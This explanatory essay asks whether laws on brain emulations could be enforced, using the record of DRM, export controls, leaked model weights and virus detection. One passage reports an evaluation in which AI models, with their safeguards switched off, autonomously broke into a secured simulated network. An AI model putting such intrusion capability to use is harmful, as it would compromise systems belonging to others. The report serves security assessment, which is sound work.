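# Detecting what software does once brain scans and emulation hardware are widespread: the record of software monitoring

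## Brain emulations as copyable software, and the rules that would depend on detection

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has made one of a human brain, or even of a mouse brain. But people have debated them since at least the early 1990s, and much of the debate is about whether the law should ban such programs, limit how many copies may run, protect them from cruelty, or regulate the work they do.

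Laws on brain emulations would be hard to enforce because an emulation would be software. Its holder could copy, run, pause or delete it in a spare room, and to a visitor the machine would look like any other busy computer. Enforcement would therefore depend on software monitoring, which here means any attempt by an outside party to find out what a program does in order to enforce a rule. Nobody has been able to try this on emulations yet, but companies and governments have tried it on ordinary software for decades. The results are the closest thing to evidence on whether a law about emulations could work.

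### Scan, emulation, hardware

Work on an emulation begins with a scan, the data file that records a brain's structure. Making the scan destroys the brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Technicians chemically fix the dead tissue, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section under an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces the neurons through them, and people then correct its mistakes. Neuroscientists call the resulting wiring map a connectome.

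At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a mouse brain take up about one exabyte (a million terabytes) and images of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes, which is too much data to steal in practice. A running model built from the images is far smaller. For a mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, or one to two terabytes in all, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The same allowance for the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain gives one to three petabytes, which would fill a cabinet of disks. That could be far too low, since nobody yet knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. Still, a thief would take the compact model rather than the images, and could copy it like any other file.

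A brain scan does nothing by itself. To turn it into an emulation, programmers must add rules for how each neuron fires and how the connections change with experience. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the original's outputs by running the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may write just like the diarist, but when asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. Building an emulation doesn't require understanding how the brain thinks. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for the futurist magazine *Extropy*, compares emulation (Hanson's word is "upload") to porting a program to a new machine,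 which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works.

Emulation hardware is any computer with enough processing power and memory to run an emulation at a useful speed. The term doesn't refer to a special kind of machine, and any computer that can run an emulation can also run many harmless programs.

### Where the research stands

Zanichelli and colleagues guess that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Of the animals they study, the fruit fly has come closest to having an emulation that outsiders can download and run.

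On 3 September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of the 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. It is the largest brain map to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The mapping took ten years and 44 person-years of proofreading, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). Two days after publication Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, had used the map to steer a fly around the game Minecraft, with help only from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Others connected it to Doom, a rhythm game and a robot. One hobbyist project, documented in *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), runs all 166,700 neurons on a single consumer graphics card at 1.46 times real time, taking visual input from a webcam and controlling a small walking machine.

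"We have not uploaded flies", writes Mineault (2026) in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a review of the September demonstrations. The map records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the neurons' electrical properties. Modellers guess these values. In the simplest version, they give every neuron identical settings and tune one constant for the whole brain by trial and error. An earlier fly model, which the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed in March 2026, walks and grooms but cannot form a memory, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026).

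Emulating a mammal is much further off. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain, with some 120,000 neurons. In a human sample of about the same size, people have fully proofread 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. Cost has been as big an obstacle as any. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the traces by hand another $7–21 billion. The proofreading estimate now looks too high. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI tracing reduces the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", and probably a few decades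 away. That forecast came out with the 2025 report, before a student and an AI model did in two days what Smith did, and it may be too cautious about the programming.

### What an enforcer would have to see

To enforce a ban on emulation, an inspector must decide whether a given program is an emulation. Under the definition above, that depends on how the program works internally. A chatbot that talks exactly like a dead relative may not be an emulation, while outsiders would see only tax returns from a real emulation that was used to prepare them. The September flies give some idea of how much work checking takes, even when the source code is available. Mineault checked the demonstrations with available code and found that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. In some, the programmer had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, which made the fly's wiring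 irrelevant. An expert could find these problems by reading the source code, but they would not have been apparent to a police officer looking at the screen.

Enforcing a limit on copies requires counting emulations, which is difficult when they can be paused. Hanson points out that the same technology gives emulations both backups and copies. A saved file restores a person if it is started after the original has been destroyed, but creates a second person if the original is still running. An inspector therefore learns little from finding a stored file without also knowing what is running, where, and from which scan it descends. The count can also change within an hour. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a paper for the institute now known as MIRI, imagines employers who save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task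 and delete it when the task is done. A monthly inspection of such a firm would find only one worker and one file. Hanson would prefer that governments tax copies rather than ban them, but collecting the tax would require the same count.

Mistreatment of emulations would be hard to detect. An emulation could be tortured, in Hanson's phrase, "without leaving any direct physical evidence". Its holder could then restore it to a state saved before the torture began, leaving it with nothing to report. One response is to regulate how emulations are built, which is easier to check than what they experience. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher on the ethics of emulation, suggests in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that scientists treat emulated animals as if they could suffer, and give them virtual painkillers or leave out the pain systems. An inspector could check for either measure, given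 access to the program and someone able to read it. Chomanski (2022) considers separately what might protect humanlike and animal-like emulations. The distinction matters for enforcement because only humanlike emulations could ever lodge a complaint.

Wage and safety laws would depend on facts that the employer completely controls. Hanson expects wages in each trade to fall nearly to the lowest that any one capable emulation would accept, because that emulation can be copied until it fills the trade. A legislature might respond with a minimum hourly wage, but an emulation running at a hundred times human speed works a hundred hours for every hour on the office clock, so an inspector would need to know its speed as well as its pay. Shulman expects firms to try to produce better workers by altering emulations in ways that mimic drugs or surgery, and most of the alterations to leave the subject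 impaired or mentally ill. The firm would delete those subjects, so a safety inspector would have to see the experiments as they ran or find records that the firm had good reason not to keep.

Any method of detecting such things will make mistakes, which are measured by two rates. The detection rate is the share of real violations that the method flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of cases without a violation that it wrongly flags. Even a tiny false alarm rate can make most flags wrong, because computers that follow the rules would vastly outnumber those that break them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 computers out of a billion are running a forbidden emulation, and that a method has a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 990 of those computers and about a million others, so roughly one flag in a thousand is correct. If a share *p* of computers is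 breaking the rules, and the detection and false alarm rates are *d* and *f*, the share of flags that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is very small, most flags will be wrong unless *f* is even smaller.

A different problem with the detection rate is that calculating it requires knowing how many violations the method missed, and successfully concealed violations don't appear in the statistics. Even a large number of arrests or takedowns doesn't show what share of violations was detected.

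### Leaked scans, public software, cheap hardware

An enforcer has to look inside private computers only when scans have leaked, emulation software is public and emulation hardware is cheap, all at the same time. If any of these conditions is not met, the enforcer has something easier to watch.

As long as only a few people or organizations hold brain scans, a regulator can license them and audit their storage. The laboratories that make scans are also easy to notice. The Wellcome estimate that Schons cites assumed that scanning a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes running in parallel for about five years. But a single theft might abruptly end this stage, because nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it.

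A thief who has a scan but no software has a very detailed map of a brain and no way to run it. While only a few groups know how to turn such maps into running minds, enforcement can concentrate on those groups, for instance by requiring them to keep the program on their own servers and sell only its services. This stage hardly existed for the fly. The builder of the rig in *Fly Rig Anatomy* took the neuron settings from a 2024 scientific paper, published two years before the male fly's map came out.

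Expensive hardware also helps the enforcer by confining emulations to large, visible sites with large bills. How long this help lasts may depend on which technology arrives last. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 histories in which emulation becomes possible once computing power, scanning and neuroscience are all ready, and calculated how many emulations a million dollars would run on that day. When computing power came last, a single emulation cost between a million and a billion dollars, and society would have had years of warning from emulations of smaller animals. When scanning or neuroscience came last, computers had kept improving in the meantime, and a million dollars could run many emulations at once, in extreme cases billions or more. Computing power came last in 56% of the histories, but Sandberg says the shares depend heavily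 on the model and most of its inputs are guesses, so the percentage deserves little weight. The underlying logic still seems sound. If neuroscience comes last, hardware could be cheap from the first day, and the enforcer would never have a period when it only needed to watch large data centres.

All three conditions have held for the fly's wiring map since September 2026. The episode shows that strangers can start using a map at home soon after its release if the software and hardware already exist. It isn't evidence about how well anyone can guard a scan, because the owners gave the data away.

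### Stolen copies and emulated police

In 1994, Hanson expected illicit copying of uploads to become a serious problem, as it already was for other software. Someone who lost a single copy to pirates might end up as millions of slaves, tortured into working "in various hidden corners". He thought uploads would therefore be somewhat paranoid about security. They might prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct, and hesitate to travel as data without strong cryptography.

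Bans would work no better, according to the essay. Without a world government or strong agreements between states, some country would develop uploads anyway, so a ban elsewhere would only delay them. Even with a world government, covert uploading and copying might continue, "perhaps using cryptography to hide".

Hanson gives each of these claims a sentence or two and no mechanism, and some are stronger than others. The claim that software can torment a mind without leaving a bruise almost follows from the definition of an emulation. The claim about millions of hidden slaves depends on further assumptions. The pirate would need somewhere to run them, and a million minds on expensive machines would fill buildings that are hard to hide. The pirate would also need buyers for their work. The scenario therefore assumes either cheap hardware or hardware that belongs to other people. Cryptography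 can hide the contents of a file or message, but a computer running an emulation still draws power and takes up space.

Shulman is more hopeful about enforcement, provided the police are emulations too. He allows that regulation might hold back the emulation economy, but says enforcing it could be difficult "without emulation police officers". Businesses would be more tempted to cheat than with any software today, because emulated labour would make up a much larger share of their costs than software does now. A state could save one trustworthy officer and run as many copies as it liked, replacing each after a short spell of work with a fresh copy from the same save, so that none had time to drift in loyalty. There might be one such officer for every other resident. Shulman notes that the same force could uphold a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

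The paper extends the scheme to treaties. Two states that distrust each other would staff joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. Each team would run inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering, and every member could examine the incoming data and raise the alarm independently. To prevent spying, outgoing messages would be short and public, and the teams would regularly revert to an earlier saved state, forgetting what they had seen.

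This ingenious proposal deals with a real bottleneck, the shortage of trustworthy people to do the watching, but it does much less to address access. Even with an officer for every resident, a state can watch only the residents it knows about. To find a hidden emulation, somebody must be able to look into computers whose owners have declared nothing. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023), which Shulman wrote years later with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, called for monitoring private computers. A state also needs working emulations before it can have emulated police, so human inspectors would have to enforce the rules in the technology's first years, when the rules are new and scans may already be leaking. The pressure against enforcement could be severe. With economies doubling in size perhaps every few weeks, Shulman argues, a country that kept its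 restrictions could soon be dominated by one that had dropped them, and might give them up to keep pace.

### The theft of computing time

A pirate who can break into other people's machines does not need to own any, and this possibility is central to *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014). Peter Eckersley was chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The paper treats the danger of emulation as largely a question of whether attackers or defenders have the upper hand in computer security. If owners can in practice enforce their property rights in their machines' computing time, emulation looks comparatively safe. If computing time is easy to steal, its arrival is more likely to upset the balance of power between states.

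Theft of computing time would matter so much because a criminal with an emulation could turn a thousand hijacked computers into a workforce. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley observes that an emulation could make as many copies of itself as its resources allow, all sharing a goal and needing little management, so a thousandfold gain in resources could bring a thousandfold gain in capacity. Groups of emulations with reason to fear each other might also attack first, because if computing time is easy to steal, the group that waits is in the most danger.

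Whether openness helps or harms also depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. If they can, Eckersley and Sandberg judge that publishing the technology makes it safer, probably because many parties would then have it and none could run more minds than its own hardware can hold. If deep insecurity is unavoidable, they think openness may be more dangerous, because publication equips whoever is best at breaking into computers. They see some reason to believe that security is achievable, so they tentatively favour open scientific methods and free software.

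That advice makes enforcement harder, because open code removes one of the three obstacles to private misuse before the first emulation runs. They also suggest, more tentatively, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscience understands them, because the first generation of emulations would then be more numerous. But the scans would be stored until the software was ready, perhaps for years, and could leak at any point. Their preference for emulation to come sooner helps enforcement. Processors would be slower, so each mind would cost more to run, hardware would stay scarce, and inspectors would have fewer places to check.

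Good security would protect a computer from thieves who want its processing time, but it would also make a law against mistreating emulations harder to enforce. The law would have to reach an owner who keeps a tortured copy on their own computer, and the more secure that computer is, the less an inspector can learn from outside without the owner's help.

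## Guarding the copies: DRM, export controls and leaked files

Guarding the copies is the least intrusive way to enforce a law on emulations. If nobody outside a few licensed laboratories obtains a scan, no inspector has to look inside private computers. Film studios, record companies, game publishers and governments have all tried to control files this way. They have rarely succeeded with files they sold to the public, and have done better with programs that customers could use without receiving a copy.

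### Locks on the customer's own machine

Digital rights management (DRM) covers technical measures meant to stop the holder of a digital file from copying it or using it in unlicensed ways. Typically, the seller encrypts the file so it can't be read without a key, and supplies a player program that has the key and follows the seller's rules. The rules might let a customer play a film on three devices or use a program for an hour.

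Encryption works well when two people want to keep a message from a third, but a seller using DRM must let the customer open a file while trying to stop that same customer from copying it. The customer's machine has to contain both the locked file and the means of unlocking it, or it couldn't play the file.

In the doctoral thesis *Digital Copyright & The Alternatives*, Eckersley (2011) distinguishes access controls from copy controls. An access control determines who gets a first copy. Such controls are fairly easy to build; a website that requires payment before a download has one. A copy control tries to stop people who already have a copy from making another, and Eckersley calls true copy controls impossible on general-purpose computers. If a program can read a film to show it, somebody can alter the program to save the film too. Sellers can make this tedious, but the only reliable way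 to prevent it is to change the hardware so that the owner can no longer reprogram it freely.

An encrypted scan would have the same weakness, because a computer has to decrypt the scan before running an emulation from it. Encryption would protect a scan from a thief who took the disk without the key, but it would do little against a licensed holder who chose to break the licence.

### One copy is enough

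A lock that only experts can open would still be useful if everyone had to open it separately. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, explained in 2002 why they don't. The four engineers worked at Microsoft, which was developing DRM of its own. By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people share files without permission, including disks passed between friends. (The word now usually refers to hidden websites.)

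A seller's lock on a file has to hold against every customer if three assumptions are true: some users will get any widely distributed file in a form they can copy, people will copy a file if they can and it interests them, and fast connections link these people to one another. Anyone who opens the lock can then supply everybody else. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002) called this the "break once, infringe anywhere" model.

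A file is more likely to leak when more people hold it. Suppose each holder leaks it with probability *q*, independently of the others. With *N* holders, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. If *q* is one in a thousand, the chance is about 1% with ten holders, 63% with a thousand, and over 99% with five thousand. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Biddle and colleagues restrict their claim to goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and exclude military, industrial and personal secrets. A brain scan would begin as such a secret, and the darknet argument would apply to it only after its owner had started handing out copies.

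The paper rates policing the networks as more promising than locking the files. People need a way to search for files to share them widely, and legal action against search was effective. Central servers full of music disappeared soon after copyright holders began sending letters to the universities and companies that hosted them. Napster, which started in 1999, left the songs on its users' machines but kept the index on its own, so the courts targeted the index, and users left as the list of songs shrank.

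Later networks had no central index, but a tiny fraction of users supplied most of the files, and those users weren't anonymous. As Eckersley explains, an enforcer could join such a network like anyone else and see which internet addresses the files came from. In the United States, a copyright holder could then sue an unnamed defendant and have the internet provider reveal the name.

Biddle and colleagues expected this pressure to push sharing back into groups of friends, where outsiders would find it very hard to observe. Popular files would still spread, because many people belong to several groups. This would be a bigger problem for a law on emulations than for copyright. A studio loses almost nothing from a few dozen pirated copies of a film, and it can concentrate on the large public sites. But if people who trusted each other shared a few dozen copies of a stolen scan, there might be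 a few dozen prisoners, or many more if each holder ran several emulations.

### DVDs, songs and an encryption program

In 1999 programmers published a small program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 had made such tools illegal in principle, but the code still spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, according to Biddle and colleagues. They point out that the encryption was broken very soon after better compression, bigger disks and faster connections made it practical to share films. It may have held until then because few people had tried to break it. Similarly, if nobody stole a brain scan while there was no software to run it, that would not show that scans were well protected.

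The DVD was a huge commercial success even though its copy protection was broken. A studio can tolerate some illegal copying as long as enough people keep paying, but a law against torturing emulations has no comparable threshold that would make violations acceptable.

The designers of the next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, assumed that someone would break their system and planned for recovery. Eckersley describes three mechanisms for shutting out compromised players. For example, a studio could press new discs that would not play on a player whose keys had leaked. In 2007 a key that unlocked existing high-definition discs became public. The licensing body demanded that websites remove it, but users of the news site Digg reposted it so many times that the site gave up deleting it. The licensing body could change the keys for later discs, but films already unlocked stayed unlocked.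 This kind of recovery is useful to a studio, which has new films to protect every month, but would be much less useful to a person whose only brain scan had leaked.

Record companies were less successful. They proposed hiding marks in songs so that players could refuse unlicensed copies, but researchers quickly defeated every scheme tested. In 2005 Sony BMG's attempt to police its customers' computers with software on music CDs ended in a scandal. By 2009 the main download shops had dropped DRM. Amazon had opened a shop without it in 2007, and Apple announced in January 2009 that it would remove DRM from the whole iTunes catalogue.

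Biddle and colleagues had anticipated this on economic grounds. A locked song is less useful to its buyer than a pirated one, so a shop will probably earn more by selling the song unlocked and competing on price and convenience. Part of this argument might apply to emulations. A firm that could cheaply hire a willing emulation would have less reason to steal one, but someone who wanted an emulation to abuse would still have a reason to steal it.

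Governments have tried to stop software from leaving the country. When Phil Zimmermann released the free encryption program PGP in 1991, US rules treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. People abroad were soon using PGP anyway. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without bringing charges. In 2000 the government relaxed most of the rules.

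The rules had some effect while they lasted. American software companies sold deliberately weakened encryption to foreign customers for much of the 1990s, because they had offices and licences to lose. But the rules were ineffective against PGP, a free program with enthusiastic users. Since Zimmermann wanted people to have PGP, its spread is little evidence of whether a government can keep a file secret, but better evidence that a government cannot get a file back. An export rule on scans would probably restrain a hospital or a technology company, and fail once a copy was in private hands.

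### Protecting a game for twelve weeks

The best measurement of what DRM can achieve comes from video games. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 PC games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022 that used Denuvo, an anti-piracy product.

Volckmann looked for characteristics that would explain why pirates cracked some games sooner than others, and found none. According to heise online's *Games*, pirates didn't crack more expensive or better-liked games any faster. Volckmann could therefore treat the date of a crack as more or less random. If popular games had been cracked sooner, comparing games cracked early with games cracked late might have meant comparing popular games with unpopular ones.

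WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that a game cracked in its first week earned about 20% less in total than it would have with Denuvo intact. A crack six weeks after release reduced revenue by about 5%, and after twelve weeks the loss was close to zero. Press reports differ on the average loss. heise online gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20%, while Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* gives an average of 19%.

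Volckmann had to estimate the sales behind these figures from user reviews and player counts, according to Slashdot. All the games in the sample used Denuvo, so the comparison measures the damage from a crack but not how many customers stayed away because they disliked Denuvo. Volckmann thinks some did, and concludes that publishers have little reason to keep the protection beyond three months. Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix are among the publishers that already remove Denuvo months after launch, according to TechSpot.

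The study is good evidence that DRM can succeed if its goal is delay. A game makes most of its money soon after release, so a lock that lasts twelve weeks does nearly as much good as a perfect one. The value of delay depends on how fast the harm from a leak declines, and the harm from a leaked scan might not decline at all. Someone who stole a scan when it cost a million dollars to run could keep the file until it cost a thousand, and the person in it would be just as vulnerable.

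A delay of a few years would still have some value, because a government could use it to pass laws and train inspectors, and people would have longer to decide whether to be scanned. But twelve weeks would accomplish very little, and the Denuvo figures are no evidence that a lock on a customer's machine would last for decades.

### Leaving the program on the server

The main exception to this record is software that customers never receive. In the 1980s some companies sold programs that would run only with a small device, a dongle, plugged into the computer. Pirates usually got around the dongle. Eckersley notes that it could in theory be much stronger if it were a small computer that did some of the program's work itself. A pirate would then have to extract that part of the program or rewrite it.

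Hosted software applies this idea to the whole program, which runs on the owner's servers and sends only the results to the customer. People have used search engines billions of times without receiving a copy of the software.

Streaming protects films less well. The company keeps the master copy and the catalogue on its servers, but it has to send viewers the pictures and sound, which are what a pirate wants. Biddle and colleagues said that cable and satellite television offered "little or no protection" against subscribers who recorded what they watched, and films from streaming services turn up on pirate sites for the same reason. The companies' main defence is that paying is more convenient than looking for a pirated copy.

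An emulation at work would be more like the search engine. A client who hires an emulated accountant gets a set of accounts, not a copy of the accountant's mind. Someone who collected enough of the accountant's letters and conversation might train a language model to imitate the accountant, but the model would only be a simulation.

So a government that wanted to keep scans from spreading could require their holders to store them at a few licensed sites and sell only the emulations' work. Having few holders would keep the chance of a leak low, and inspectors would know which buildings to visit. This policy could still allow the open-source development that Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour, since programmers could publish the software that runs emulations while the scans stayed private.

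It would also be easier to find out who had leaked a scan, because there would be so few authorized holders. Studios can put a slightly different mark in each copy of an unreleased film, and Eckersley expected this to be highly effective because the recipients are few and known by name. Tracing leaks is much harder with discs on general sale. To identify a group of pirates who had broken ten players, a studio might need to see hundreds of thousands of small variations in the films the pirates released, but the high-definition system allowed only 1,024. Biddle and colleagues add that identification from such marks is statistical, so it will sometimes point to an innocent person. A mark would identify the culprit only after the scan had leaked, and nobody has tested whether a brain scan has room for marks that survive copying and leave the emulated person unchanged.

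One drawback of hosting is that an emulation could not leave the company's server, and the company could pause, copy or mistreat it out of sight. The same rule would stop people from keeping their own scans at home, which many would surely regard as the safest place. Lawmakers might reasonably accept these drawbacks to prevent leaks, but they would then need a dependable way to inspect the hosts.

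### Model weights

The closest existing thing to a brain scan is the file of an AI model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Weights can cost many millions of dollars to produce but very little to copy, and like a scan, they do nothing until someone loads them into the right software.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but couldn't delete the ones on people's own disks. The leak didn't require breaking into Meta's computers, because Meta had shared the weights with many people it couldn't supervise, any one of whom could release them.

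Meta gave away later versions on purpose, as many other developers have done with their own models. In March 2025 it said that people had downloaded its Llama models a billion times. The number of people with a copy is certainly much lower, since one programmer may download the same model repeatedly, but the figure also leaves out copies that users gave each other. By 2026, any law ordering people to delete a popular open model would have to rely mainly on their willingness to obey.

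Companies can avoid a leak like LLaMA's by keeping the weights on their own servers, but they still have to keep out thieves. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into a well-secured simulated network in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards switched off. The network had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A real data centre with alert staff might do better, but it would be rash to assume that a scan would be safe on a connected server for decades.

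### How long a copy takes

A scan's size gives it one protection that songs and games lack. Copying a file over a network takes 8*S*/*r* seconds, where *S* is the file's size in bytes and *r* is the link's speed in bits per second.

The earlier figure for a compact model of a human brain, 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes, could be too low. An emulation would need 10,000 terabytes if it divided the brain's neurons into a million billion short compartments, each with its own voltage, and stored ten changing quantities for each compartment at one byte each.

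| File | Size in terabytes | 10-gigabit link | 100-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact mouse model | 1–2 | 13–27 minutes | 1–3 minutes |
| Compact human model, lower estimate | 1,000–3,000 | 9–28 days | 1–3 days |
| Compact human model, higher estimate | 10,000 | 93 days | 9 days |
| Microscope images of a human brain | 2–2.8 billion | 51,000–71,000 years | 5,100–7,100 years |

These times assume that the thief can use the link's full capacity without interruption. The 10,000-terabyte file would take about two and a half years to transfer over an ordinary one-gigabit home connection.

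The file would also spread slowly at first. Suppose everyone who has it sends complete copies to new people, one at a time. The number of copies doubles with each round and passes a thousand after ten rounds, which takes two and a half years if everyone has a 10-gigabit link, or about three months with 100-gigabit links. Real file-sharing networks are faster, because users can pass on the first pieces while they wait for the rest. People can also send disks by post. The file fits on 334 disks of 30 terabytes each, which a van could carry.

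File size is unlikely to be a lasting obstacle to copying between willing people. When Biddle and colleagues wrote their paper, most users had 56-kilobit modems, which would take nearly eight days to download a full 4.7-gigabyte DVD. They thought only very determined or very thrifty people would download films instead of renting them, but a few years later downloading films was common.

But size could be a good defence for a host, who controls the link out of the building. A client who only talks to an emulation, or receives its written work, needs very little bandwidth. Suppose the host limits all outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, enough for a couple of video calls. A thief with complete control of the servers would then need about 250 years to send out the 10,000-terabyte file, and 25 years for a file of 1,000 terabytes. The largest of the original LLaMA models, at about 130 gigabytes,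 would take a little over a day, and a compact mouse model of one terabyte would take nine days.

The limit would have to be set in equipment that the thief couldn't reprogram from inside the network. A host with thousands of clients would need a faster link, and the protection would shrink in proportion. The limit also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the disks out by hand, so the host would have to search people at the door.

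## Reading the program: what can and cannot be learned from code

Once a scan has leaked, an enforcer may still find a computer that is running it. Suppose a court allows an inspector to copy everything on that computer and study it at leisure. The inspector would get the program's machine instructions, which the computer carries out, and possibly its source code, the more readable text that programmers write and then translate into those instructions. A short proof shows that no method of reading either one can give the right answer about every program, but it doesn't rule out methods that are right about most programs.

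### Why a perfect detector is impossible

Suppose the law forbids a certain routine, such as the block of instructions that starts an emulation. Given any program and its input, a perfect detector would always finish and correctly report whether the program will ever run that routine.

The proof that no such detector exists starts from a simpler question, whether a program will ever finish. Some programs stop with an answer and others go round in circles forever. Computer scientists call the task of telling them apart the halting problem, and no procedure solves it for all programs:

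1. Assume that a procedure *H* always reports correctly whether a given program will finish on a given input.
2. Write a program *D* that takes the text of a program as its input. *D* uses *H* to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own text. If *H* reports yes, *D* loops forever. If *H* reports no, *D* stops.
3. Give *D* its own text. If *H* reports that *D* will finish, *D* loops forever, and if *H* reports that *D* will loop forever, *D* stops. *H* is wrong either way, so *H* cannot exist.

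The forbidden routine now takes three more steps:

4. Take any program *A* that doesn't contain the routine, and any input *x*. Write a program *B* that first runs *A* on *x* and then, if *A* finishes, runs the forbidden routine.
5. *B* runs the routine exactly when *A* finishes. A perfect detector, applied to *B*, would therefore reveal whether *A* finishes.
6. That would solve the halting problem, so the detector cannot exist either. (Leaving the routine out of *A* doesn't make the problem easier, because a programmer could write *H* and *D* without it too.)

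For example, *A* might search the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture in arithmetic. The inspector would then have to settle the conjecture to find out whether *B* will ever start an emulation.

If *B* ever runs the routine, an inspector who keeps *B* running will eventually see it do so. But no amount of waiting will establish that *B* never runs it. An inspector can therefore hope to confirm a violation, but may be unable to confirm that a program is compliant.

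Henry Gordon Rice generalized the argument in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem covers any property of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. Examples include whether a program ever prints the number seven and whether it always calculates income tax correctly. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

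Rice's theorem applies only to properties that depend solely on a program's inputs and outputs. Being an emulation isn't one of them, because a simulation with different internal workings could give the same outputs. Some questions about internal workings are easy to answer. For example, an inspector can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it and counting. Other questions can't be answered by any general procedure. The six steps above prove this for the question of the forbidden routine, without using Rice's theorem.

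### The first viruses

In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Fred Cohen (1984), then a doctoral student in California, considered a program that runs a virus detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector clears it. The detector is therefore wrong whether it clears the program or flags it. Cohen may have been the first to use this kind of argument about catching forbidden software, although the paper cites an earlier result that nobody can prove even some simple protection systems safe.

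*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) extended the argument to detectors that watch a program's behaviour and to deciding whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. The second extension matters for emulations because an enforcer would probably have a copy of any well-known emulation program and would want to recognize altered versions, but no general method can recognize them all.

In November 1983 Cohen also tested a virus, which had taken eight hours to write, on a shared Unix computer. In each of five trials it gave Cohen full control of the system within an hour, and the average time was under thirty minutes. The administrators then banned further security experiments, including adding records that might have helped trace viruses. Cohen concluded that the only provably safe policy was isolation, which few users would accept because they want to share programs.

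The antivirus industry grew anyway. Cohen had pointed out that any given virus can be caught by some detector, even though every detector can be evaded by some virus. A company that sees new viruses every day can therefore be useful as long as it keeps updating its detector.

False alarms and missed detections both remain common. VirusTotal (2025), a service that runs files through many antivirus products, compared those products with an AI tool that reads a program's code. The traditional products flagged 67 programs in the sample as malicious, and the AI tool flagged 164. Thirty of the 67 were false alarms from Microsoft's product, which Microsoft confirmed and corrected. The comparison gives no detection rate for either method because nobody knows how many malicious programs both missed.

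### What the proof leaves open

The halting argument assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so if it receives no input, it must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state. In principle, a detector could wait to see which. But one gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits, so this exception has no practical value.

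Time limits are more useful. An inspector can find out whether a program will run the routine within the next hour, on inputs the inspector already has, by running the program on those inputs for an hour and watching.

A detector can also be wrong about *B* and its relatives while being right about nearly everything people actually write. As Evans (2017) puts it in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Most programmers want their colleagues to understand their code. An undisguised emulation program would be especially easy to recognize, because it would have a petabyte or more of brain data and a loop that repeatedly updates billions of neurons.

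Law enforcement mostly deals with people who have something to hide. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur's review of undecidable problems in malware analysis includes detecting programs that misbehave only when triggered. Most code-checking tools look for ordinary bugs, which nobody has deliberately hidden, so their success probably overstates how well an inspector would do against a determined offender.

An enforcer can get around the theorem by rejecting every program that a checker cannot verify. The Linux operating system does this with small programs that users load into its core. A checker examines each program before it runs and blocks it unless it can establish that the program will finish and will use only permitted memory. Such a checker can have a detection rate of 100%, but it also raises false alarms by blocking some harmless programs. Programmers have learned to write in a style that the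 Linux checker accepts.

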